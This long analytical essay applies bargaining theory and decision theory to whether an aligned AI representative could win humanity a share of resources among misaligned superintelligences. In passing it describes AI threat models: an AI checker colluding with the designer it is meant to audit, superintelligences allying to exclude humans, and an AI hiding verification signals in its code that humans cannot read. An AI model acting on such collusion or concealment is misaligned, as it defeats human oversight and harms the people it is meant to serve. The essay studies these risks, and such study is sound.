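# Whether a seat in bargaining among superintelligences gives humanity leverage without power of its own

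## The question and the bargaining terms behind it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at every kind of thinking. Writers on the long-term future often suppose that several will exist at once, with different goals and none strong enough to overrule all the others. Such AIs would have good reason to divide resources by agreement, since fighting destroys resources they all want, but it is much less clear what humans would get.

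In item 34 of his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and wrote that in the natural outcome "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He attributed this to humans' inability to reason reliably about the code of such minds. One superintelligence might inspect another's code and work out whether it will keep a promise, but a human could not, and so could not take part in deals that depend on knowing this.

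Suppose people set one AI to check another AI's designs for sabotage. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through. If the checker can verify the commitment, the two have a deal that excludes the people who hoped to play them off against each other. Unless the AIs' goals are exact opposites, both will usually prefer some division of the universe to a fight, so they do not need similar goals to make a deal.

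Not everyone accepts this picture. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, is optimistic that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies to both the book and Yudkowsky that AIs might check each other perfectly well and still treat humans as an unchecked government with little need of them would. A comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* raises a different objection. AIs that merely seek power for themselves are at odds with each other too, so the commenter expects AIs that partly share human values to form the more natural coalition, and the selfish ones to combine against it. That could well happen, but humans would then do well because some powerful AIs cared about them, which would tell us little about what humans could get from AIs that don't.

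### Sending a representative

If the problem is that humans cannot read the other side's code, an obvious remedy is to give a loyal AI a seat in the bargaining on humanity's behalf. That AI would be as able as any of the others to read code and to have its own code read.

*The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes a smaller version of this idea. The post addresses the worry that most people will lose their power once their labor has no value, and one of its main proposals is to give every person an aligned AI representative that would advise them and act for them directly. The post expresses optimism that this would resolve most of the problem if it happens early, while people still have power for the representatives to use. In response to that condition, a commenter asked what moves an AI is supposed to make for a worker whom robots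 outperform at everything, when such people "don't really have any resources to bargain with". The post was about individuals dealing with companies and governments, but the objection applies at least as well to one representative facing a group of superintelligences.

The proposal and the objection concern two different things a seat might supply. A representative could make humanity a party that the others understand and trust. It could perhaps also give the others something to lose by leaving humanity out, but achieving one does not guarantee the other.

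Suppose one AI discovers a weapon that could kill every human and every rival AI, and binds itself not to use it on any agent that can inspect its code and has verifiably made the same promise. The rival AIs qualify for this protection, but humans don't. A representative would help humanity a great deal here, because it could read the promise and make one in return. Now suppose instead that the AIs agree to cooperate with agents of similar strength and to take what they like from weaker ones. The representative could read this agreement too and prove that it would keep its word, but that would not protect humanity, because the agreement only protects agents about as strong as the AIs.

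Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, once offered Yudkowsky an analogy to lawyers. Prosecutors and defense lawyers speak the same jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo answered that lawyers would not want to, and Yudkowsky said that building even one AI that would not want to is the alignment problem. I take both replies to be about what protects a human lawyer's client, which is numbers, courts and police, and lawyers' ordinary decency, rather than about communication.

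We assume that humanity's representative is loyal, which is a big assumption, and that the other AIs understand it completely and believe what it tells them. We also assume that it can neither threaten them nor offer them much. Would they give it a share of the gains, and if so, why?

### The vocabulary of bargaining

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains several of the terms economists use for bargaining through the sale of a house. Aruna owns the house and would sell it for £50,000 or more. Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, and the £20,000 gap is the surplus, the total they gain by agreeing. If both are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for somewhere to live and Aruna is in no hurry, the price could be close to £69,000.

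The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Without a deal, Aruna keeps a house that is worth £50,000 to her, and Mohan keeps his money.

An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks for good and dealing elsewhere or alone. Aruna has one if another buyer has made her a firm offer. If that offer is £59,000, Muthoo argues that the price stays at £60,000, because Mohan was going to pay that anyway and knows that Aruna will not walk away from £60,000 to collect £59,000. Treating the offer as her new disagreement point and splitting the remaining £11,000 equally would wrongly put the price at £64,500. If the offer is £65,000, Mohan has to match it.

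Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, noted that economists had often made the tempting mistake. They tested the two predictions, and the prediction that outside options matter only if a bargainer would really leave performed well against the conventional one. The theory behind it is more complicated than the house example suggests. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller facing two buyers and get the price the principle predicts when strategies depend only on the current state of the game. Without that restriction, very patient players can agree on any price from half the higher buyer's valuation to the full valuation.

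When several AIs bargain with humanity's representative, the outside options that matter are mostly the AIs' own, because each AI may be able to leave and make a deal with the others.

The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have if the others did not exist. It can be higher than the disagreement point. Suppose a shopkeeper earned £1,000 a week before a protection gang arrived, and would earn £400 if she refused to pay and they smashed her windows. She will agree to hand over £300 and keep £700, which leaves her better off than if she had refused but worse off than if she had never met them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this distinction central to relations between humans and AI: bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, so a peaceful and efficient agreement that both sides accept can still leave the weaker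 side below its baseline. The claim that humanity "gains" from a treaty among AIs is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what the gain is measured from.

A veto is the power to stop the others from getting the gains of an agreement. For example, Aruna's brother has a veto over the sale of a house if he owns half of it and no sale is valid without his signature. A seat may or may not include a veto, because the others may be able to go ahead without the person who holds it.

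Leverage is the broader ability to make others worse off by withholding something or doing them harm. The only electrician in a village has leverage because she can refuse to come, and a neighbor with a drum kit has it because he can play at midnight. Mohseni traces human leverage over AI to the same two sources: the AI's dependence on what humans supply, and the harm humans could do to it if bargaining failed. A veto is leverage through withholding consent, but something must enforce it. The brother's signature matters because a court would undo a sale made without it.

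### Nash's solution for two parties

None of these terms settles how the parties will divide a surplus. The standard answer for two parties comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each fully aware of what the other wants. He measured each person's satisfaction on a numerical scale, set to zero for the outcome if they fail to cooperate, and let them agree to lotteries between bargains as well as to definite ones.

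He then laid down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The parties should not settle on a bargain if another one is better for both. If their positions are perfectly symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they would choose some bargain from a large set of possibilities, they should still choose it after losing some of the possibilities that they were not going to use. Exactly one rule satisfies all this. The parties choose the bargain that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

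(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the bargain, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

The proof rescales each person's units, which are arbitrary, so that the bargain with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that bargain and the remaining chance of the original one would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest available product. So the set of bargains fits inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that larger set, the symmetry and efficiency conditions require the solution to be the bargain where both gain 1. By the last condition, removing the extra possibilities doesn't change the solution, so the same bargain solves the original problem.

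When the parties bargain over money, or anything else they can freely transfer and value in direct proportion to its amount, the rule gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and if talks fail, the stronger one gets 40 and the weaker one gets nothing. The surplus is 60, so each gains 30, and the split is 70 to 30. The product of the gains is 30 × 30 = 900. Moving five units either way lowers it to 875, and an even split of the 100 units would lower it to 500.

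The weaker party, like humanity's representative, has nothing without a deal. It still gets 30 because the stronger party can get only 40 alone and needs its agreement to reach the remaining 60. If the stronger party could get 90 alone, the split would be 95 to 5. If it could get all 100, there would be no surplus, and the weaker party would get nothing, however patient or trustworthy it was.

Nash explicitly assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Each therefore has a veto over the entire surplus, and neither can make threats. Allowing threats changes the split. If the stronger party can do damage when talks fail, leaving the weaker one at −20 instead of 0, the surplus becomes 80. Each side gains 40 over its disagreement point, so the stronger party gets 80 and the weaker one gets 20. If the weaker party had 25 units before the stronger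 one appeared, it has rationally accepted a deal that leaves it with less than it had.

The veto is harder to take for granted once there are more than two parties. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's conditions extend to any number of players, although no model of the actual haggling among many players has become standard. If Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences and one representative have equal bargaining skill and can divide the surplus freely, the extended rule gives each party 1/21 of it, or a little under 5 percent. Five percent of the reachable universe would be an extraordinary result for humanity. But this calculation assumes that a single refusal sends all 21 parties back to the disagreement point. If the 20 AIs can sign an agreement among themselves and carry on, they may lose very little when the representative refuses.

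There are three possible answers to what the representative would get. It might get a share just by having a seat, because the others follow a norm of dividing things among everyone present or because they reward reliable cooperation. It might get a share only if it also has a veto that the others cannot get around, or contributes something they cannot easily replace. Or it might get nothing, even with a formal veto, if the others can take what they want and ignore the objection.

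## A worked example: three powerful AIs and humanity's representative divide 100 units

Three powerful AIs (A, B and C) and humanity's representative (H) are dividing 100 units of something they all want, such as galaxies. Each considers twice as many units twice as good, and each can give units to the others. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones H's share depends on.

### When everyone must consent

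Under the most generous rules, the 100 units become available only if all four sign, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Nash's rule picks the division with the largest product of gains, which is 25 each, for a product of 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, or 390,625. Giving the AIs 30 each and H only 10 would lower the product to 270,000. H contributes only its signature, but the AIs get nothing without it, so H gets an equal share.

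Now suppose that A, B and C would each have 20 units if the talks failed, while H would still have 0. The surplus is 40, and each party gains 10. The AIs end with 30 each and H ends with 10. If the AIs could count on 30 each without a deal, H would get only 2.5. H can still block any agreement, but the AIs lose less when it does.

A veto alone doesn't guarantee the equal split, which also depends on what the parties expect of each other. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and the other two must both accept. As long as waiting a round reduces the value of a player's share by no more than half, any division can be the outcome, including one that gives a single player everything.

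Even when all three players hold a veto, one of them can end up with nothing. Suppose everyone expects player 3 to get nothing. Player 3 gains nothing by refusing, because the next proposal will be the same. If it asks for more on its own turn, it has to leave one of the others with less than half the cake. That player would refuse, because everyone would then expect it to get the whole cake in the next round.

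If the players ignore the history of the talks and always behave the same way in the same position, only one outcome is possible. Four players who each lose 1 percent of the value per round would get between 24.6 and 25.4 units each. That is close to Nash's answer, but the assumption rules out the kind of shared expectation that could hurt H.

### When the AIs can go ahead without H

Nash's rule for several parties ignores deals among only some of them. Suppose A, B and C can make all 100 units without H, and any smaller group makes 0. Economists have two standard ways to account for such deals.

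The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each party the average amount its arrival adds to what the group can make together, taken over every order in which the four parties could arrive. The last of the three AIs to arrive adds 100, and each AI is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 33.3. H adds nothing whenever it arrives, so it is called a null player and its Shapley value is 0.

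Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, adapt these to games in which the parties choose actions:

- The parties share everything that is available.
- Interchangeable parties get the same amount.
- A null player gets nothing.
- If the parties play two unrelated games, each party's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

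The zero for H is therefore Shapley's assumption. Someone who thinks everyone present should get something would reject the third condition, and the calculation could not refute them.

The core does not require that condition. It consists of the divisions that no group could improve on by leaving and acting alone. If H received 1 unit, A, B and C would have 99 between them, but they could get 100 by leaving. The same reasoning applies to any positive amount, so H gets 0 in every division in the core.

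H had 25 units when everyone had to consent. It now has none because the AIs no longer need it to sign, even though the total is the same and H may still attend the talks.

### When H adds a little

Suppose instead that A, B and C can make 98 units by themselves, and all four can make 100. Every other group still makes 0. H adds 2 units if it joins last and nothing otherwise. It is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Each AI gets about 33.2.

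The condition about unrelated games gives the same answer and makes the reason clearer. Dividing the 100 units is equivalent to dividing 98 that only the AIs have to agree on, plus 2 that need agreement from all four parties. H is a null player for the 98. It has the same veto over the other 2 as each AI, so the four split those equally.

The core allows H anything from 0 to 2. If H asked for more than 2, the AIs would do better without it.

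The AIs might also bargain with H as a bloc, acting as a single party and settling their own shares separately. The bloc has 98 without a deal and H has 0, so there are 2 units of surplus and each side gets 1. Surprisingly, this doubles H's share. When the AIs bargain separately, each is indispensable to the deal, so together they have three of the four equal claims on the surplus, but as a bloc they have only one of two.

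H's share depends heavily on whether its signature or contribution is replaceable. Using an extension of the Shapley value that also accounts for threats, Kohlberg and Neyman estimate what officials could extract in bribes for approving many building projects, if they had to approve all or none. A single official gets about a quarter of the projects' total value. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42 percent between them. If either one's approval is enough, they get only about 8 percent between them, because developers can go to the other one.

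This suggests that humanity should not send two independent representatives if either could sign a deal on its behalf, because the AIs could play them against each other, as people sometimes hope to do with AIs.

The same thing happens to a party with something useful to offer. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, a market research firm knows which of two technologies customers will prefer. Its knowledge raises the expected earnings of two other firms from 2 to 4, and it receives 1. If a second research firm knows the same thing, each research firm gets only a third of a unit. H might know things about humans that the AIs want to know, but this knowledge would be worth much less if the AIs could get it from someone else.

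### When the parties can make threats

The bloc has treated H's fallback as fixed at 0. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties influence what would happen if they failed to agree. Each side first announces what it will do in that case, and the announcement is binding. They then bargain as usual, with the announced actions setting the disagreement point.

When the parties can transfer units freely, H gets

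½ × total + ½ × (H's fallback − the bloc's fallback)

With no threats this is 50 + ½ × (0 − 98) = 1, as before. The result depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, so a threat helps the party making it only if it would hurt the other side more than it would hurt that party.

Suppose H can destroy 10 of the bloc's units but would lose 4 of its own by doing so. The fallbacks become 88 for the bloc and −4 for H. H now gets 50 + ½ × (−4 − 88) = 4, and the bloc gets 96. The threat narrows the gap between the fallbacks by 6 units, so H gets 3 more units than it would without the threat. If H would lose 10 units or more by carrying out the threat, it would gain nothing from it.

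If the AIs bargained separately, H would gain less from the same threat. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula for several parties gives it 2 units instead of 4, assuming that it can destroy only what the AIs have already made. The share is smaller because each of the three AIs has its own claim, whereas a single party would split everything with H equally.

Now suppose that H cannot threaten anyone, but the bloc can make H lose 20 units without losing any itself. The bloc's fallback stays at 98 and H's falls to −20. H gets 50 + ½ × (−20 − 98) = −9, and the bloc gets 109. H receives none of the 100 units and gives the bloc 9 of its own. If humanity already had 20 units that nobody was bargaining over, it would keep 11.

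H accepts because −9 is better than −20, although −9 is still below its no-interaction baseline. H could reduce its loss if it had a threat of its own. For example, if it could destroy 10 units while losing 4 itself, it would end at −6.

A party that cannot act can still lose from threats. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, only two of the three players have choices to make, and if those two coordinate, everyone gets 2. Because their choices affect how well off the third player is, it gives each of them two-ninths of a unit so that they won't use their threats, and keeps a little over 1.5. If humans depend on the AIs for food, air or a habitable climate, humanity's representative may face similar demands even if it has no power.

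Such threats may not be credible. If the talks fail, H would be 4 units better off not carrying out its threat to destroy the bloc's 10. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that an opponent can dismiss a threat unless the party making it would want to carry it out. They therefore stress that Nash's result applies only when the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats.

Kohlberg and Neyman show how much a credible threat matters with a game in which player 1 chooses between two outcomes. Either player 1 gets 1 unit and player 2 gets 5, or both get 0. If nobody believes player 1 would choose 0, they get 1 and 5. If player 1 can bind itself to choose 0, the game's value becomes 3 for each player. If player 1 could lose one additional unit by making that choice, its share falls to 2.5.

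Superintelligences might be able to make their threats more credible by showing each other their code to prove what they will do. They might also deal with each other repeatedly, which could make threats more credible too. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in an unlimited series of games than in Nash's single one. Both would help H make its threat credible, if it had one. But the bloc needs them less, because it loses nothing by hurting H.

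### When a strong party can leave

Suppose the AIs still bargain as one bloc, threats are ruled out, and the bloc can get only 40 units without H. If 40 is the bloc's disagreement payoff, the bloc gets 70 units and H gets 30, as in the earlier two-party example. If the bloc would have to quit the talks to get those 40 units, the outside option principle predicts an even split.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, explain the difference by modeling the haggling itself. Two parties take turns making offers. In one version they want to agree because they are impatient, and in the other because each refusal risks ending the talks. As the impatience or the risk becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution in both versions, but the right disagreement point depends on which of the two motivates the parties to agree.

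Suppose first that a share is worth 10 percent less to each party if it arrives one round later. The proposer needs to offer the other party only as much as it would get by waiting. If the proposer takes x, the other party must get 0.9x, since it could take x itself in the next round. The two shares add up to 100, so the proposer takes 52.6 and the other party gets 47.4. If waiting a round reduces the value of a share by only 1 percent, the shares are 50.25 and 49.75. An option to leave for 40 makes no difference to the bloc here, because the bloc never receives an offer as low as 40.

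Now suppose that the parties don't mind waiting, but an outside event could end the talks at any moment and leave the bloc with 40 and H with nothing. H has more to fear from another round than the bloc does, so it makes larger concessions. The split moves to 70 for the bloc and 30 for H.

The bloc's position is similarly strong if it receives the 40 while the talks are deadlocked. Muthoo calls this an inside option. His example is the pleasure a homeowner gets from living in her house until she sells it, which can help her get a better price without walking away from the buyer.

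The table shows what H gets under the two assumptions as the bloc's alternative improves.

| What the bloc can get without H | H's share if this is the bloc's disagreement payoff | H's share if the bloc must quit to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 98 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The distinction is worth 20 units to H when the bloc's alternative to a deal is mediocre, 1 unit when that alternative is nearly as good as a deal, and nothing when the bloc can get everything alone.

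Superintelligences could probably keep running their factories and launching probes while H withheld its consent. That would give them an inside option, so H should expect the less favorable column. A bloc would be in a weaker position if it had to abandon a shared project and start again somewhere else.

The principle did well in the experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, but it depends on the rules of the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that it assumes a party must hear the other side's offer before leaving. Shaked studied fast markets in which people make binding deals by telephone. A party there can hang up as soon as the other refuses its offer, so it can present the offer as final. In some equilibria the other party believes this, and in others it doesn't. AIs that can make binding deals in a fraction of a second may bargain more like the telephone traders than like two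 people at a table.

H could also be someone else's outside option. Suppose A can make 100 units by working with B or 60 by working with H, but not both. B will have to give A at least 60, because A could otherwise work with H. The Shapley value gives H 10 units for providing this alternative. In the core, however, H gets nothing, since A and B can make the full 100 without it. A may be able to use humanity to get a better deal from B without having to give humanity anything in return.

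### When the strong parties are rivals

So far A, B and C have had no trouble working together. H might do better if they were competing for control.

Before C is added, A has 49 percent of the power, B has 48 and H has 3. Any group with at least 51 percent can take all 100 units. No party can do this alone, but any two can: A and B have 97 percent together, A and H have 52, and B and H have 51. Each party is pivotal in the same number of orders of arrival, so the Shapley value gives each of them 33.3 units, even though H has only 3 percent of the power.

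If A and B instead have 40 percent each, C has 17 percent and H has 3, any two of the AIs have a majority. H could give a majority only to a group with 48, 49 or 50 percent, and no group has that share. H is therefore a null player, as Luxembourg was in the votes of the early European Economic Community. H still has 3 percent, but its Shapley value has fallen from 33.3 to 0.

Even where H is pivotal, 33.3 is an average and isn't guaranteed. In the 49, 48 and 3 case, the core is empty, so no division is stable. Any two parties can take all 100 units, so each pair would have to receive 100 between them to have no reason to break away, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. If A and B agree on 50 each, H can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer H 50, and so on. H could end up with a large share, or with nothing if A and B make a binding agreement before H can make a counteroffer.

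A weak party benefits especially from competition if it controls something scarce. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official with a single license to grant and several applicants who would all earn the same from it. If the license is worth 100 units and there are three applicants, the official gets 75, but would get only 50 if the three applied as one party. The applicants gain by uniting because they are substitutes for one another, whereas A, B and C lost a little by uniting when they were all indispensable.

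The commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* who expects partly aligned AIs to form a coalition compares them to the Allies in the Second World War, who could unite around a shared commitment to democracy. The commenter sees the Axis as an alliance of necessity that would probably have turned on itself if it had won.

The post argues that AIs with unrelated goals could still ally first. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices, which would let them reach an understanding without discussing it. They might also combine their goals in a new AI, verify that it gave each goal the agreed weight, and hand over their resources to it. They would have no reason to teach humans how to verify it, because another member would reduce their own shares.

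Much of this depends on humans being slow and poorly informed. In the post's analogy, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and each soon learns what the tribe has offered the other. A representative as capable as the other AIs would not have this problem, since it could attend every meeting and check every agreement. Its offers would still have to compete with what the powerful AIs could offer each other.

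H's share depends on how much a fight would destroy. Suppose A and B can share 100 units peacefully, but if either joined H to overpower the other, the fight would destroy 30 units. H then adds 70 units if it arrives second and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value falls from 33.3 to 23.3. If the fight would destroy everything, H gets 0. Superintelligences with very destructive weapons would therefore have little use for H as an ally against each other, even if neither could win alone.

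The commenter objects to the post's history, pointing out that colonial powers fought one another constantly and native peoples took sides. Asked how often this left the colonized better off, the commenter doesn't claim that it generally did, but points out that outcomes varied and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The choice of allies may well have mattered. But being pivotal protected the Cherokee only while rival powers were competing in the region. The United States forced most of them off their land in the 1830s, when it no longer had a serious European rival there.

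H would face the same danger after a victory. If A and H defeated B, A would have nearly all the remaining power and would no longer need H's 3 percent. H would keep its share only if A had already made a commitment it could not undo, or if A wanted humans to do well.

### When H can use only a little

In the final case, everyone must again consent and all fallbacks are 0, but H has no use for more than 5 units. Perhaps humanity wants only a few galaxies.

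Nash's rule gives H all 5 units and each AI 31.7. Moving a unit from the AIs to H reduces their gains by a small fraction and increases H's gain by a large fraction, so the product of all the gains keeps rising until H is satisfied.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule based on different conditions. It considers the most that each party could possibly gain from an agreement, and gives everyone the same fraction of that maximum. Each AI could gain at most 100 units and H could gain at most 5. If everyone gets a fraction t, then

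100t + 100t + 100t + 5t = 100

so t is about 0.33. Each AI gets 32.8 units and H gets about 1.6, which is a third of what it can use.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved their result for two parties. Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) extended and modified it for larger groups. Imai's rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In this example it gives the same division, because nobody can get a larger fraction without someone else getting a smaller one.

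The number of parties has a large effect here too. If the AIs bargained as a bloc, the most the bloc could gain would be 100, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give H 4.8 units, almost as much as the 5 it gets from Nash's rule.

H's modest needs help it only because it has a veto. If A, B and C could make all 100 units without H, they would still have to give up 5 units to satisfy it completely, and neither the Shapley value nor the core would give them any reason to do so. If they could make 98 as a bloc, H's consent would add only 2 units. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would then give H 1 unit, whether it could use 5 or 50.

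### Which assumption set H's share

H is equally loyal and trustworthy in every version of the example. These are the assumptions that changed its share:

| Situation | Units for H | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| All four must sign, and all fallbacks are 0 | 25 (Nash) | H can block everything |
| The AIs have 20 each without a deal | 10 (Nash) | H can block only 40 units |
| The AIs can make all 100 without H | 0 (Shapley value and core) | The AIs can go around H |
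| The AIs can make 98 without H | 0.5 (Shapley value); at most 2 (core); 1 (bloc) | H contributes 2 units, and the number of parties affects how they split them |
| H can also destroy 10 units at a cost of 4 | 4 (Nash with threats) | H can hurt the bloc more than itself |
| The bloc can instead cost H 20 units for free | −9 (Nash with threats) | H is vulnerable |
| A bloc with only 40 units elsewhere | 30 or 50 | Whether the bloc has to quit to get them |
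| Power of 49, 48 and 3, with a majority of 51 | 33.3 (Shapley value) | Neither rival can win alone |
| Power of 40, 40, 17 and 3, with a majority of 51 | 0 (Shapley value) | No group needs H's 3 percent |
| All four must sign, and H can use only 5 units | 5 (Nash); 1.6 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Which idea of fairness the parties accept |

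## The paperclip maximizer and the partner that always cooperates

The worked example held H's trustworthiness fixed, but being trustworthy might be worth something by itself. Some people expect this because of logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such agents can cooperate where standard game theory prescribes mutual betrayal. Will Eden, for example, suggested on Twitter that an AI that wanted only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons.

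Nate Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that this misunderstands the theory. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where several of these theories originated. He says such agents cooperate when cooperating gets them more of what they want, and have no general goodwill toward cooperative partners.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

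In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines four billion people with a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximizer, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips and can make them from the same substance. The two sides meet only once. Each can cooperate, or defect by seizing extra substance for itself, which destroys some of it.

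| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, the maximizer gets one more paperclip by defecting, and the humans save another billion people by defecting. If both sides reason this way, they end up with 1 billion lives and 1 paperclip, although both would prefer the 2 billion lives and 2 paperclips they would get by cooperating. Yudkowsky chose these stakes so that readers would not want to cooperate out of kindness, since few people would give up a billion lives so that a machine could have two paperclips.

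The argument for defecting assumes that neither side's choice depends on the other's. Logical decision theory drops that assumption when it is false. Its best-known test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Soares points out that leaving the $1,000 makes you more money on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But if someone fills the closed box without trying to predict you, an agent using logical decision theory takes both boxes.

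The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. Suppose the humans try to copy the maximizer's choice and succeed with probability q. The maximizer expects 2q paperclips if it cooperates and 3 − 2q if it defects, so it should cooperate when q is above 75 percent. A representative that could read the maximizer's code would easily be that accurate.

If the humans are replaced with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it, the maximizer's partner is perfectly predictable, but nothing the maximizer does can change what is written on the rock. The maximizer can have 2 paperclips or 3, so it takes 3.

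| Partner | Paperclips if the maximizer cooperates | Paperclips if it defects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 3 | Defects |
| Never cooperates | 0 | 1 | Defects |
| Cooperates only if the maximizer does | 2 | 1 | Cooperates |
| Cooperates only if the maximizer does, but the maximizer can manage alone | 2 | 3 | Defects |

In the last row, the maximizer has found a way to produce substance S without help. It can still leave some for the humans, but they have nothing to withhold if it doesn't, so their policy gains them nothing even though it is as conditional as in the row above.

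### Programs that read each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) made this distinction precise by studying programs that can read each other's source code before playing. CooperateBot always cooperates, like the rock. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" therefore meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists. The two programs need not be identical or even written in the same language,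 and nobody has to enforce the agreement.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a flaw. They fix it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

Because most people would feel sorry for CooperateBot, the paper compares it to a cold virus. Someone with a cold could help the virus by infecting their friends, and the virus could mutate into something much nastier, though it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always cooperates, but nobody infects their friends to reward the virus for not mutating. To an AI that doesn't care about humans, a representative that cooperated unconditionally would be much like the virus.

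"The way to avoid being defected against is to stop being cooperate-rock", Soares writes. A representative can easily do this, since FairBot is as honest as CooperateBot and no harder to predict. A loyal representative should be built like FairBot, but the prisoner's dilemma gives each player something to withhold, and H may have little or nothing to withhold.

The result also does not cover how to divide a surplus. Barasz and colleagues leave open how their programs would behave with more than two players, and note that it is harder to imagine three agents agreeing on how to split a prize that a majority can award.

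### What a representative changes in Soares's argument

In much of his post, Soares discusses humans who hold a paperclip maximizer in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. He thinks the AI would hack its way out. Even if it couldn't, the humans would have to make their decision depend on what the AI would actually do much later. If they release any AI that looks about 50 percent likely to keep its word, an AI that plans to betray them gets out just as easily as an honest one and ends up with twice as many paperclips.

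The AI could even arrange its mind so that other superintelligences can verify its promises but humans can't. In Soares's example, it hides a password in parts of its code that humans don't understand, then cooperates only with partners that can find it.

A representative that could read the code would find it too. The representative could also tell what share the AI was actually offering, and describe what humanity wanted in terms the AI could not misread. Soares thinks that anyone able to do all this could build an aligned AI instead and wouldn't need the trade. In this scenario, humanity already has an aligned AI that lacks only power.

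His warning about competition still applies, because another AI may be able to underbid humanity. In one commenter's example, humans refuse to release AI A, which wants paperclips, unless it promises them half the universe. If it won't, they will release AI B, which wants staples. A can agree with B to turn the humans down if B, once free, makes three quarters of the universe into paperclips and keeps a quarter for staples. A then gets three quarters instead of half, B gets a quarter instead of nothing, and the humans get nothing. Making their cooperation conditional doesn't help the humans here, because A can get more by dealing with B.

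Another commenter agrees that decision theory will not get humanity a large fraction of the universe, but argues that a misaligned AI might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. Soares treats one star system as roughly one part in 2⁷⁵ of the reachable universe, so even a trillionth would be tens of billions of star systems. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become so confident that humans had not really read its code that it would keep even the last star.

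That reply fails against a representative that can actually read the code. But the AI would still need a reason to give anything in return, such as a slight concern for humans or a trade with someone who has that concern. The representative doesn't create either reason by being cooperative.

### When others would punish mistreating the rock

Soares allows one exception, in which a maximizer does better by cooperating with rocks. Suppose 10 percent of the partners an agent expects to meet are rocks. The other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. Under the payoffs above, a maximizer that cooperates with everyone gets 2 paperclips per game. If it defects against rocks, it gets 3 from each rock but only 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.2.

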